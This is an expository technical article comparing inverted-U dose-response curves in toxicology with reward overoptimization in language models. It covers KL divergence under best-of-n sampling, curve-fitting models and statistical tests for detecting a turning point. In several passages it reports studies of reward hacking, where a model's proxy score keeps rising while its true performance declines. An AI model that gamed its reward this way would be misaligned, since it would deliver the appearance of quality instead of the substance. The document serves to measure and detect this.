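# Detecting inverted-U relationships between optimization pressure and true performance

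## Doses, rewards and curves that rise and then fall

In an inverted-U relationship, a response rises and then falls as the quantity acting on it increases. Toxicologists see this pattern when they give animals or cells increasing doses of a chemical, and machine-learning researchers see it when they optimize a language model more and more strongly for a score that only approximates what they want from it.

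*Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reviews an experiment in which mice received injections of 3.75 to 100 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight. They moved about more than undosed mice at every dose except the highest. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plots a curve of the same shape for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge's marks as the reward. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing, to 72%.

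### Doses and responses

A dose is the amount of a substance that an animal, a person or a cell culture receives. The response is what the experimenter measures afterward: distance moved, liver weight, number of tumors. A control group goes through the same experiment at dose zero and provides a baseline. OECD's *Repeated dose 90-day oral toxicity study in rodents*, an international test guideline, uses the usual design of several groups of animals, each given one dose level. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that independently receives a dose. Often that is one animal, but when researchers dose pregnant mothers and measure the pups, the unit is the litter, because all the pups in a litter share one dosing.

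A dose-response curve is monotonic if it never reverses direction. It may still bend, as *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (2009) points out. A curve is nonmonotonic if its slope changes sign somewhere in the range of doses examined, a definition EFSA took from a review of hormone-like chemicals by Vandenberg and colleagues. The turning point is the dose at which the response stops rising and begins to fall.

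The words "in the range examined" matter because a study can miss a reversal that lies outside the doses it tests. Without its top dose, the caffeine experiment would have found only stimulation. The definition also gives no procedure for deciding whether the slope really changes sign when the measurements are noisy and come from only a few groups. More and colleagues acknowledge this gap. One odd group can produce an apparent reversal, and the fall in the caffeine curve rests on a single dose.

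Hormesis is the narrower idea that a substance stimulates or benefits an organism at low doses and inhibits or harms it at high ones. Hugo Schulz described it in the 1880s, when he found that many poisons sped up yeast metabolism at low concentrations. According to *Hormesis: induction by Aloe vera extracts and individual constituents* (2026), the stimulated response typically peaks only 30–60% above the control level, at doses 10 to 20 times below the threshold of toxicity. At higher doses the response falls, crossing the control level at what *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health* (2006) calls the zero-equivalent point. According to that article, hormesis is one specific kind of nonmonotonic curve, with a characteristic height and width. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, objected that people often call a curve hormetic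 without any evidence about its mechanism. The objection seems fair, and it is a reason to use the neutral word "nonmonotonic" for reward curves, since nobody has shown that the biological regularities apply to them.

### Rewards and distance from the starting model

Developers want to optimize a language model for qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy, which people have to judge carefully and at some expense. So they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the human judgments. Its output is a proxy reward, the score that the optimization directly raises. A proxy reward can also come from an AI judge that applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, as in the medical example. The gold reward is the measure that stands for true performance in a study, and a gold label is one measurement of it on one answer.

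Studies differ in what they use as the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. The gold reward is correct by construction in that setup, but elsewhere it is only a better measure than the proxy. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models, credits a criterion only if all three agree, and describes the result as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

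The reference policy is the model before optimization, where a "policy" is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Optimization pressure is how hard a developer pushes the model away from the reference policy toward higher proxy reward.

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes the distribution of delivered answers without changing the model, and KL divergence measures the size of that change. If π(y) is the probability of an answer y after optimization and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers drawn after optimization. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's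 law* (2022) gives a special case in which a filter lets through only answers from a set that has probability p under the reference policy. The divergence is then −log p, so keeping only the top 1% of answers gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy follows from ranking. An answer's proxy quantile u is its rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Under the reference policy, u is uniform. The best of n independent draws has a quantile below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log of the ratio of this density to the uniform density is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over best-of-n answers is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

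| Answers drawn per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Nats added by the next doubling of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

After the first few doublings, each further doubling of the number of answers per prompt adds only log 2, about 0.69 nats. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 answers adds the same amount as going from 64 to 128, but takes 8,192 more answers per prompt instead of 64.

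Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no single answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that limit is about 0.008 nats. The formula should therefore be accurate for paragraph-length answers but inaccurate for one-word answers.

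Reinforcement learning applies pressure by changing the model. At each training step, the model generates answers, the proxy reward scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers save models from various steps to evaluate later. To keep the model near its starting point, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence. The exact solution to this penalized problem is the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(λ × proxy reward), with λ = 1/β. No other policy has a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but training only approximates the tilted policy. A KL budget is a simpler constraint that sets the largest divergence an optimization may reach.

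### How far the correspondence holds

| Toxicology | Reward optimization |
|---|---|
| Dose | Optimization pressure: n, KL divergence or training steps |
| Response | Gold reward |
| Control group | Reference policy |
| Dose group | One value of n, or one saved model |
| One measurement on one animal | One gold label |
| Experimental unit: an animal or a litter | In reinforcement learning, a whole training run |
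| Zero-equivalent point | The pressure at which gold reward is back at the reference policy's level |
| (nothing comparable) | Proxy reward |

The cell is empty because toxicologists have no second curve that is easy to measure at every dose and keeps rising past the turning point.

Hormesis and the reward curve both involve a gain over the control level followed by a loss, but their missing data lie at opposite ends. Hormesis researchers study doses below the toxic threshold, where standard tests place few doses. People who optimize a reward usually have plenty of measurements at low pressure and are unsure what happens at higher pressure. The closest toxicological parallel is therefore a downturn at high doses, such as the one in the caffeine experiment. Another occurs in the Ames test for mutations, where a high dose can kill the bacteria that would have shown the effect. *Chemical Effects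 on Breast Development, Function, and Cancer Risk* (2022) describes a third kind, in which animals at the top dose lost weight and developed no more mammary tumors than controls, although lower doses had produced a significant increase. Lower body weight itself makes such tumors less likely. That downturn concealed a harm, whereas a fall in gold reward is itself the harm, but the sampling problem is the same.

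Doses also differ from KL divergence in that an experimenter sets them directly, for example by giving a group 100 mg/kg. In best-of-n the experimenter chooses n, which determines the divergence. In reinforcement learning the experimenter chooses the number of steps, the learning rate and the penalty, but the divergence is partly an outcome. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that after the same number of steps it was smaller for a larger model. KL divergence in a training run is therefore more like the concentration of a drug in the blood than the dose injected. It is also a poor scale for comparing methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it that way. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

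Successive saved models from one training run depend on each other, unlike the separate groups of animals in a dose-response study. The model at step 600 was trained from the model at step 240, so any accident early in the run affects both. Evaluating one run every 20 steps for 600 steps therefore gives thirty points on a curve but only one experimental unit.

### Why extreme doses are rare in the data

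OECD (1998), an earlier version of the 90-day guideline, required at least three dose levels and a control. Each additional group needs more animals, and most toxicological studies have few groups. With four points, only one may lie beyond the turning point of an inverted U. Some designs also examine tissue from the low- and middle-dose animals only if the high-dose animals show lesions. If the response has fallen back to the control level at the top dose, researchers don't examine tissue from the doses where it was elevated.

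Ethics limits the highest dose that can be tested. Under the 1998 text, that dose should cause toxicity "but not death or severe suffering". NC3Rs (2024), a British body that works to reduce animal experiments, describes similar advice that the European Chemicals Agency issued in 2022 for reproductive studies. The agency was partly concerned that doses set too low could miss real hazards. By convention, many studies also stop at 1,000 mg/kg per day. ECETOC (2021), a research body funded by the chemical industry, argues that going higher gains little, since effects around or above that limit accounted for at most 4% of the hazard classifications it examined. People are rarely exposed to amounts anywhere near these, so epidemiology seldom provides data for the top of the range.

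Studying reward optimization takes computing time and labels. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats. Gold labels are even scarcer than computing time. The stronger judge in the medical example cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic evaluation. Human experts cost more than either judge.

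Early stopping also leaves the falling side of the curve mostly unrecorded, because a developer who sees quality slip ends the run and releases an earlier saved model. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model in successive rounds, training for the final models stops after round two or three. One model continued to round five, purely as a stress test. A KL penalty can have much the same effect as early stopping, as it did on gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

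### Whether, where and how soon

Researchers often conflate whether the curve turns, where it turns and how soon anyone can know, although these questions call for different evidence.

An imperfect proxy does not guarantee that true performance will rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it never does harm. Wahi also lists other shapes from earlier theoretical work, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Immediate decline may also occur in practice. In a run on health questions that *MetaRubric* (2026) describes, the stronger judges' scores fluctuated but declined overall while the training reward rose. A study that assumes an inverted U will estimate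 a largely meaningless turning point even for a curve like this.

The measured curve may also bend because of errors in the gold judge, even if true performance does not fall. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the proxy rises. That is correct, but they concede that the argument does not cover a judge whose errors change as the model's style changes. They also looked at individual criteria and the model's outputs for further evidence.

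The location of a curve's peak can be very uncertain even when the curve is known to rise and then fall. *Perinatal Bisphenol A Exposure Increases Estrogen Sensitivity of the Mammary Gland* (2007) reports inverted-U curves for the effect of estrogen on the growth of milk ducts in two strains of mice. The doses of maximum effect span a fourfold range in one strain and a fiftyfold range in the other. Sparse sampling can also lead to underestimates of the peak's height. *Hormesis: Path and Progression to Significance* (2018) reports that the maximum stimulation observed in studies with a single dose below the toxic threshold was only about 20% over controls, compared with the usual 30–60%.

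Timing the turning point is even harder, because the first scores after it differ very little from the score at it. In the medical example, the gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below its best. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed figure), each average over the 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 0.95 points, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 1.3. A three-point fall would then stand out only modestly from noise. A one-point fall, which might be all there is shortly after step 240, would not stand out at all. Scoring the same prompts each time reduces the noise, and more labels reduce it further, but each extra label adds the cost of using the stronger judge.

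## Curve models with a benefit and a harm

A curve model uses the measurements at every dose together, whereas comparing scores two at a time leaves most of them unused. The model can therefore locate a turning point more precisely, if the true curve has roughly the shape its formula allows. The usual formulas combine a benefit and a harm that both grow with the dose. The response rises while an extra unit of dose adds more benefit than harm, and the turning point comes where the added benefit and added harm are equal.

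### Mutation and killing in the Ames test

The Ames test checks whether a chemical causes mutations. It uses strains of *Salmonella* that cannot make histidine, a nutrient they need (*SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains*, 2025). A mutation that repairs this defect lets a bacterium grow into a visible colony, so the number of colonies measures the number of mutations. But many chemicals that cause mutations also kill bacteria, and dead bacteria form no colonies.

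Margolin, Kaplan and Zeiger (1981), in *Statistical analysis of the Ames Salmonella/microsome test*, treated mutation and death as competing risks. Suppose that repairing mutations strike at random, on average m₀ + m₁D times per bacterium at dose D, where m₀ covers the mutations that happen without any chemical. The chance of at least one is then 1 − exp(−(m₀ + m₁D)). If lethal damage also strikes at random, cD times on average, the chance of surviving is exp(−cD). With T bacteria on the plate, the expected number of colonies is

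T × [1 − exp(−(m₀ + m₁D))] × exp(−cD).

R Documentation's *Mutagenicity assay* gives an equivalent formula. Because mutations are rare, the bracket is very nearly m₀ + m₁D, and the expression simplifies to

(a + bD) exp(−cD).

Here a is the expected count at dose zero, b is the number of colonies each unit of dose would add if nothing died, and c is the killing rate. The first factor rises with dose while the second falls. Setting the slope to zero gives a turning point at D = 1/c − a/b. With a = 20, b = 2 and c = 0.01, the turning point is 100 − 10 = 90, where the expected count is 81 colonies. The count does not return to 20 until a dose of about 360. Fitting this formula does not force a peak onto the data, because if b is smaller than ac, the turning point is below zero and the curve falls from the start.

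The curve is nearly flat at the top, with expected counts of 77 and 78 at doses of 60 and 120, barely below the maximum. A count that averages 81 has a standard deviation of about 9 if colonies appear independently (a Poisson distribution), so an average over three plates has a standard error of about 5. An experimenter could easily see the highest count at 60 or 120 instead of 90.

Margolin and colleagues treated the fall as a nuisance because they wanted to measure mutagenic strength, which is b, the slope at dose zero after adjusting for toxicity. People who study reward curves care about the fall itself, so they need to adjust for the rising factor, since an error in it will distort the estimate of the falling one.

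*Modeling the Ames test*, also from 1981, describes how to fit such curves. The method searches for the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. It then fits the curve again without the exponential decay term and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse. The method uses every plate, whereas an analyst who fits only a rising line has to discard the high-dose plates.

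The counts that Margolin and colleagues compiled for the chemical quinoline have become a standard example. The last column comes from a closely related formula, exp(2.203 + 0.311 log(D + 10) − 0.000974D). The statistician Norman Breslow estimated its coefficients, which MultiBUGS's *Salm* reproduces.

| Quinoline (µg per plate) | Colonies on three plates | Average | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
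| 0 | 15, 21, 29 | 21.7 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 16, 18, 21 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| 33 | 16, 26, 33 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| 100 | 27, 41, 60 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| 333 | 33, 38, 41 | 37.3 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | 20, 27, 42 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

The highest average is at 100 µg, but the fitted curve peaks at 0.311/0.000974 − 10, or about 309 µg. Neither figure is very reliable. The coefficient that produces the fall is only 2.2 standard errors from zero, and changing it by one standard error in either direction, with the other coefficients fixed, moves the peak to about 210 or 570 µg. Plates at the same dose also varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts, so Breslow's model adds plate-to-plate variation of roughly 27%.

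Many laboratories divide the average count at each dose by the control average instead of fitting a curve. Butturi-Gomes and Zocchi (2018), in *The Salmonella/microsome mutagenicity index revisited*, point out that using this ratio assumes the chemical is not toxic at the doses tested. For quinoline, the ratio drops from 2.0 at 100 µg to 1.4 at 1,000 µg. They found no evidence at any dose that quinoline more than doubled the count, partly because three plates per dose give very wide confidence intervals.

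Other data show a much clearer reversal. Piegorsch, Simmons and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical modeling and analyses of a base-specific Salmonella mutagenicity assay*, tested cumene hydroperoxide, an industrial chemical, on three independently grown cultures. They scored small wells as positive or negative instead of counting colonies. Out of 432 wells per dose, 8 were positive in the controls, and 7, 32, 51 and 9 at doses in the ratio 1:5:10:25. All three cultures peaked at the third dose and fell back to about the control level at the fourth. Comparing only the top dose with the control would have shown no clear effect. The turning point could lie anywhere between the second and fourth doses.

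### Two formulas that agree on the turning point

*A web-based tool for designing experimental studies to detect hormesis* (Casero-Alonso, Pepelyshev and Wong, 2018) compares two inverted-U formulas on data from a US Environmental Protection Agency test of waste water. The test exposes water fleas to several concentrations of the water and counts their young.

The first formula, the extended Gompertz model, adds a benefit and subtracts a harm:

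t₁ − t₂d + (t₃/t₄)(1 − exp(−t₄d)).

The response at dose zero is t₁. Each unit of dose removes t₂ young, at every dose. The benefit starts at t₃ young per unit of dose and fades at a rate set by t₄, so its total never exceeds t₃/t₄. The slope is t₃ exp(−t₄d) − t₂, which gives a turning point at log(t₃/t₂)/t₄ if t₃ is larger than t₂.

The second formula, the linear-logistic model, multiplies a rising factor by a falling one, much like the Ames formula:

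(t₁ + t₂d)/(1 + exp(−t₃)d^t₄).

As before, t₁ is the response at dose zero, but t₂ is now the number of young gained per unit of dose. The denominator, which represents the harm, halves the numerator at a dose of exp(t₃/t₄), and t₄ controls how abruptly the harm sets in around that dose.

For the water fleas, Casero-Alonso and colleagues plot the Gompertz curve with parameters (22, 10, 15, 0.09) and the linear-logistic curve with (22, 4, 8, 4). The turning points are 4.5 and 4.4, respectively. The zero-equivalent points, where the number of young returns to the control level of 22, are 9.7 and 8.2.

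| Dose | Extended Gompertz | Linear-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.56 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| 3.12 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| 6.25 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| 10 (not tested) | 20.9 | 14.2 |
| 12.5 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

The two curves never differ by more than two young at the five doses in the experiment, but they differ by almost seven at a dose of 10. Both zero-equivalent points fall between doses of 6.25 and 12.5, where there are no data, so their locations depend on the choice of formula. They are also sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Raising the linear-logistic t₄ from 4.0 to 4.4 moves the zero-equivalent point from 8.2 to 6.4, and lowering it to 3.6 moves the point to 11.3.

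Another defect of the Gompertz curve is that its harm never levels off, so it predicts a negative number of young at doses slightly above 14. With t₄ = 0.15, the prediction becomes negative at a dose of about 10, which is inside the tested range, so Casero-Alonso and colleagues rejected that value.

A good fit is not enough to show that the two parts of such a formula describe real processes. At its turning point, the fitted Gompertz curve adds a benefit of 56 young to a baseline of 22 and subtracts a harm of 45. The experiment measured only the difference between benefit and harm, and quite different pairs of curves could produce nearly the same difference. The Ames model has better support for its two parts because mutation and death are known processes, and an experimenter could measure survival separately. Gao and colleagues' formulas for gold reward also subtract a loss from a gain,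 and a good fit would not by itself establish what causes the loss.

### Older formulas and their built-in limits

The linear-logistic model is a special case of one that Brain and Cousens proposed in 1989 for herbicides, which can stimulate plants at low doses. Their formula is

L + (R − L + fD)/(1 + (D/e)^b),

where R is the response of untreated plants, L is the response at extremely high doses and f is the rate of stimulation near dose zero. The parameters b and e shape the decline, and setting L to zero gives the linear-logistic model. The stimulation fD grows without limit, so the curve comes down to L only if b is greater than 1. Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, note that this makes the model unsuitable for data with a gentle decline.

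Cedergreen and colleagues replaced fD with f exp(−1/D^a), which levels off at f, after fits of the Brain-Cousens model showed no significant hormesis in 51 herbicide data sets. The new formula adequately fit 69% of them. It is more flexible, but changing a model because it showed no effect makes a false discovery more likely, unless the new model is then tested on new data.

Belz and Piepho fitted both models to 23 data sets on root growth, covering four plant species and 15 chemical stressors. Both models described eight of the data sets equally well, one model was better for 14, and neither could describe the last. Where both fitted well, their estimates of important doses, such as the turning point and the zero-equivalent point, differed by at most 26%. Where one was wrong, the estimates differed by up to 1,768%.

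Ordinary measures of fit did not reliably identify the wrong model. Both models missed the stimulation in one data set, where two doses were significantly above the control in a direct comparison, yet each had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of the variation explained) of 0.934. In five other cases the Cedergreen model fitted better numerically but showed no significant hormesis. Belz and Piepho preferred the Brain-Cousens model in those cases, partly because it did show hormesis, but they concede that a judgment based on fit could favour the Cedergreen model. Choosing a model because it shows hormesis is circular when the question is whether the curve turns at all.

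Even with a suitable formula, estimating the decline requires data on the falling side of the curve. *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships* (2023) compares the same two models on enzyme data. The Brain-Cousens curve fitted one series satisfactorily, but too few measurements covered the decline, so the article treats its steepness and the zero-equivalent point as uncertain.

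Toxicologists use the Hunt-Bowman model (2004) for harmful outcomes such as tumors, where hormesis appears as a dip in risk, so the curve is U-shaped rather than an inverted U. According to *Inference for the existence of hormetic dose–response relationships in toxicology studies* (Kim, Bartell and Gillen, 2016), the risk at a dose d up to a threshold τ is the risk at dose zero plus αd − (α/τ)d², with α negative. Above τ, the risk follows an ordinary rising logistic curve. Testing for hormesis then means testing whether τ is greater than zero.

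The first piece is a parabola, so the dose with the lowest risk is always τ/2, halfway to the zero-equivalent point. Many real curves need not fit this pattern. In the worked Ames example, the turning point is 90, about a quarter of the zero-equivalent point of about 360. The slope also changes abruptly at τ. *Optimal experimental design strategies for detecting hormesis* proposes smoother alternatives in which the threshold is implicit.

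### How high doses can decide a question about low ones

A model with the wrong shape fits some observations more closely than others. Observations far from the rest have high leverage, meaning that the fitted curve has to pass close to them. If an analyst fitted a straight line to the quinoline data with dose on a linear scale, the observation at 1,000 µg would have a leverage of 0.92 (the maximum is 1). The line would pass almost exactly through the average at that top dose, whatever the results at 10 or 33 µg.

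Curved formulas have a similar weakness when one parameter affects the curve at both low and high doses. Casero-Alonso and colleagues test for hormesis by checking whether the curve rises at dose zero. In the extended Gompertz model the slope there is t₃ − t₂, but t₂ also sets how fast the response falls at high doses. A steeper fall at the top dose can therefore change the estimated slope at zero even if every low-dose measurement stays the same. If the formula is right, using the high-dose data this way is efficient, because they carry information about t₂. But if the harm begins only above some threshold, the test can be wrong about low doses.

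Kim and Sanders (2017) developed the method in *Model Averaging with AIC Weights for Hypothesis Testing of Hormesis* because of this problem. Studies with yes-or-no outcomes need large samples to detect hormesis directly, so researchers with small samples use parametric formulas to gain statistical power, and a wrong formula does the most damage when samples are small. Reward curves probably have the opposite problem, since a formula could closely fit the many measurements at low optimization pressure and still put the turning point in the wrong place.

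### Averaging over models

One response is to fit several models and weight each by how well the data support it. A common weight is proportional to exp(−AIC/2), where AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log of the likelihood. With two models whose AICs differ by 2, the one with the lower AIC gets a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27. *bmd*, which describes software for estimating the doses that regulators use, explains that this is better than picking the best-fitting model, which ignores the uncertainty about the choice and can produce a supposedly safe dose that is too high.

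A semiparametric model instead combines a formula with a more flexible curve fitted to the data. *Dose response curve estimation a semiparametric mixture approach* uses a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever fits better. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the formula if the formula is correct, and otherwise the flexible curve. Kim and Sanders average several semiparametric models. They report that this gave more credible p-values than averaging parametric models, and recommend it when the true curve does not follow a parametric formula.

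Kim, Bartell and Gillen dropped the formula entirely. They use one model in which risk rises at every step from dose zero, and a separate model for each intermediate dose, in which risk falls until that dose and rises afterward. With Bayes' theorem, they calculate the probability of each model given the data, then add the probabilities of all the models with a dip to get the probability of hormesis.

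Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated experiments with six doses and 50 animals per dose. The table gives the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of hormesis to data from a curve with a dip than to data from a steadily rising curve. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than chance. The multistage model is a smooth formula that permits an asymmetric dip. Kim and colleagues also used it to generate the rising curve and the asymmetric dips. The averaging results are for vague prior assumptions.

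| True dip in risk | Where the dip ends (share of top dose) | Hunt-Bowman | Multistage | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.580 | 0.579 |
| Symmetric | 1/4 | 0.653 | 0.842 | 0.887 |
| Symmetric | 1/2 | 0.881 | 0.968 | 0.943 |
| Asymmetric | 1/4 | 0.521 | 0.877 | 0.828 |
| Asymmetric | 1/2 | 0.715 | 0.981 | 0.946 |

Averaging was the best method or close to it throughout. The Hunt-Bowman model was nearly useless for the shorter asymmetric dip. No method reliably detected the narrowest dip, which had only one tested dose between its ends. With 30 animals per dose, all the methods generally did worse, but their ranking was much the same.

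These figures measure only how well a method ranks data sets, and the probabilities themselves were badly off. On data from the two simulated curves without a dip, averaging with vague priors gave hormesis average probabilities of 0.82 and 0.85, up from a prior probability of 0.5. The multistage model gave 0.33 and 0.35. A researcher who trusted a probability of 0.85 from the averaging method would often report a dip that did not exist.

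That weakens the method's result for a real experiment, in which rats received one of seven doses of cadmium. Testicular tumors developed in 18% of the controls, in 3% to 13% of the rats at the four lowest doses, and in 72% and 83% at the two highest. Averaging gave a probability of hormesis close to 1, and the parametric models gave probabilities between 0.82 and 0.88. The data suggest a dip, but it depends heavily on the control group, where 8 of 45 rats had tumors. The parametric models' average estimates of where the dip ends also differed, at 4.9, 7.3 and 8.0 µmol/kg. All three are below 10 µmol/kg, a dose at which the observed tumor rate was still lower than in the controls.

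Averaging also cannot replace missing measurements. With equal weights, the two water-flea curves would give an average zero-equivalent point of 8.9, but both estimates are guesses about a range of doses that nobody had sampled. Testing a group of water fleas at a dose of 10, where the curves predict 21 and 14 young, would give better evidence for choosing between them.

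## Statistical tests for a change of direction

Measured averages often rise and then fall even when the true curve is flat. Suppose K dose groups of equal size all have the same true mean. Their observed means are equally likely to fall in any of K! orders, and only two of these, steadily up and steadily down, contain no reversal. The probability of at least one reversal is therefore 1 − 2/K!, which is 92% for four groups and 98% for five. An inverted U, in which the means rise steadily to a peak away from both ends and then fall steadily, appears by chance in 25% of experiments with four groups and 12% of those with five.

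Reward curves usually rise at first, so the more relevant case is a plateau. If true performance has leveled off over the last three evaluations, noise alone will put the final score below an earlier one two times in three. With ten evaluations on the plateau, this happens nine times in ten. A developer who treats any drop below the best score as a sign of decline will nearly always find one, and testing again after each evaluation makes false alarms even more likely.

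Statistical tests are meant to limit such errors. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may contradict, and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The choice of null hypothesis matters a great deal for an inverted U, because in some well-known tests it is that no dose has any effect, and rejecting that is not evidence that the curve falls.

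### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

Researchers most often fit a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and check whether c is significantly negative. Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, found this approach in all of the dozen or so economics and psychology papers they looked through. But a negative c only means the fitted curve bends downward, and a curve can bend downward while still rising.

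The logarithm is a good example, because log(x) rises forever. According to Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018), quadratic regressions can wrongly classify it as U-shaped (a term that here includes inverted U's) up to 100% of the time. A short calculation shows why. If the x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quadratic closest to log(x) is

−3.33 + 8x − 5x².

The least-squares quadratic fit to log(x) between 0 and 1 peaks at x = 0.8. From there to x = 1 it falls by 0.20, while log(x) rises by 0.22. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of this wrong curve more precise. The false peak stays at 80% of the largest x for any range that starts at zero. So if gold reward rose steadily with the logarithm of n, a quadratic fitted to evenly spaced values of n would show a turning point at about 80% of the largest n tested.

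Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found what looks like the same error in a published study of creativity. The study had 188 workers rate their AI use on a seven-point scale and their supervisors rate their creativity. The fitted quadratic rose and then fell. AI-use scores ran from 1 up to 2 for 38% of the workers and between 6 and 7 for fewer than 10%. Creativity rose steeply among the light users, and a quadratic fitted to a steep rise followed by a flatter stretch must eventually fall. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the decline among heavy users disappeared, although all the heavy users were still in the data.

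### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one straight line to the low x values and another to the high ones. The test detects an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second is significantly negative. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains that the true curve does not have to consist of straight lines, because a regression line estimates the average slope over a region whatever the curve's shape.

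The hard part is deciding where to split the data. Nelson and Simonsohn first split it at the peak of a fitted quadratic, which turned out to be the least powerful of the options Simonsohn later compared. Simonsohn's own code, *R/twolines.R*, now works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth, flexible curve to all the data.
2. Find the highest point of that curve within the middle 80% of the x values.
3. Mark as the "flat region" every x value in that middle range where the curve plus one standard error is above the highest point.
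4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit the two lines, and divide each slope by its standard error. Call the sizes of the results t₁ and t₂.
5. Move the split to the quantile t₂/(t₁ + t₂) of the flat region.
6. Fit the two lines again, and report an inverted U only if the slopes have the right signs and each has a p-value below 0.05.

Step 5, the "Robin Hood" rule, reassigns data from the stronger line to the weaker one. If t₁ is 6 and t₂ is 2, the quantile is 0.25, so the split moves down from the middle of the flat region to its 25th percentile, and the falling line gains the points in between.

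The two lines do not have to meet. Simonsohn warns that forcing them to join can produce many false positives, because each slope then also depends on data from the other side. A reader, Yair Heller, constructed an example in which the first version of the test had a false-positive rate of about 20%, with more noise on the flat part of the curve than on the rest. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary.

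The two-lines test can change the conclusions of published work. A study of sports teams used quadratic regressions to argue that too much talent hurts performance in both basketball and soccer. When the same researchers ran the original version of the test, the decline was significant for basketball (p = 0.026) but not for soccer (p = 0.53).

Having few data points past the peak seriously weakens this test. The split always lies below the 90th percentile of the x values, so if the true turning point is in the last tenth of the data, the second line includes points from the rising side. With five equal dose groups and a split at the fourth, the second line compares just two groups. In the medical example, suppose the gold score fell in a straight line by three points between steps 240 and 600, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.95 points at each evaluation. Even an analyst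 who knew where the peak was would have to wait about 220 steps past it before the expected slope was two standard errors from zero. At step 300, the expected slope would be only 0.4 standard errors from zero.

The choice of split may also bias the test, because the highest point of a noisy curve is often high partly by luck, so the points after it tend to be lower. Ganz (2022), in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, proposed fitting three flexible models that allow no change of direction, exactly one, or several. In more than 200,000 simulated data sets, this method controlled false positives better than the two-lines test and had more power (the chance of detecting a real inverted U). Combining the two methods brought further gains.

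### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, keep the quadratic but test its slope, b + 2cx, at both ends of the data. For an inverted U, the slope has to be positive at the lowest x and negative at the highest. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these conditions fails, so a researcher needs a significant result at both ends, and the overall p-value is the larger of the two p-values.

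At the 5% level, the test is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the turning point, not just the estimate, lies inside the range of the data. A quadratic's turning point is at −b/(2c), and because this is a ratio, the researcher calculates the interval with Fieller's method.

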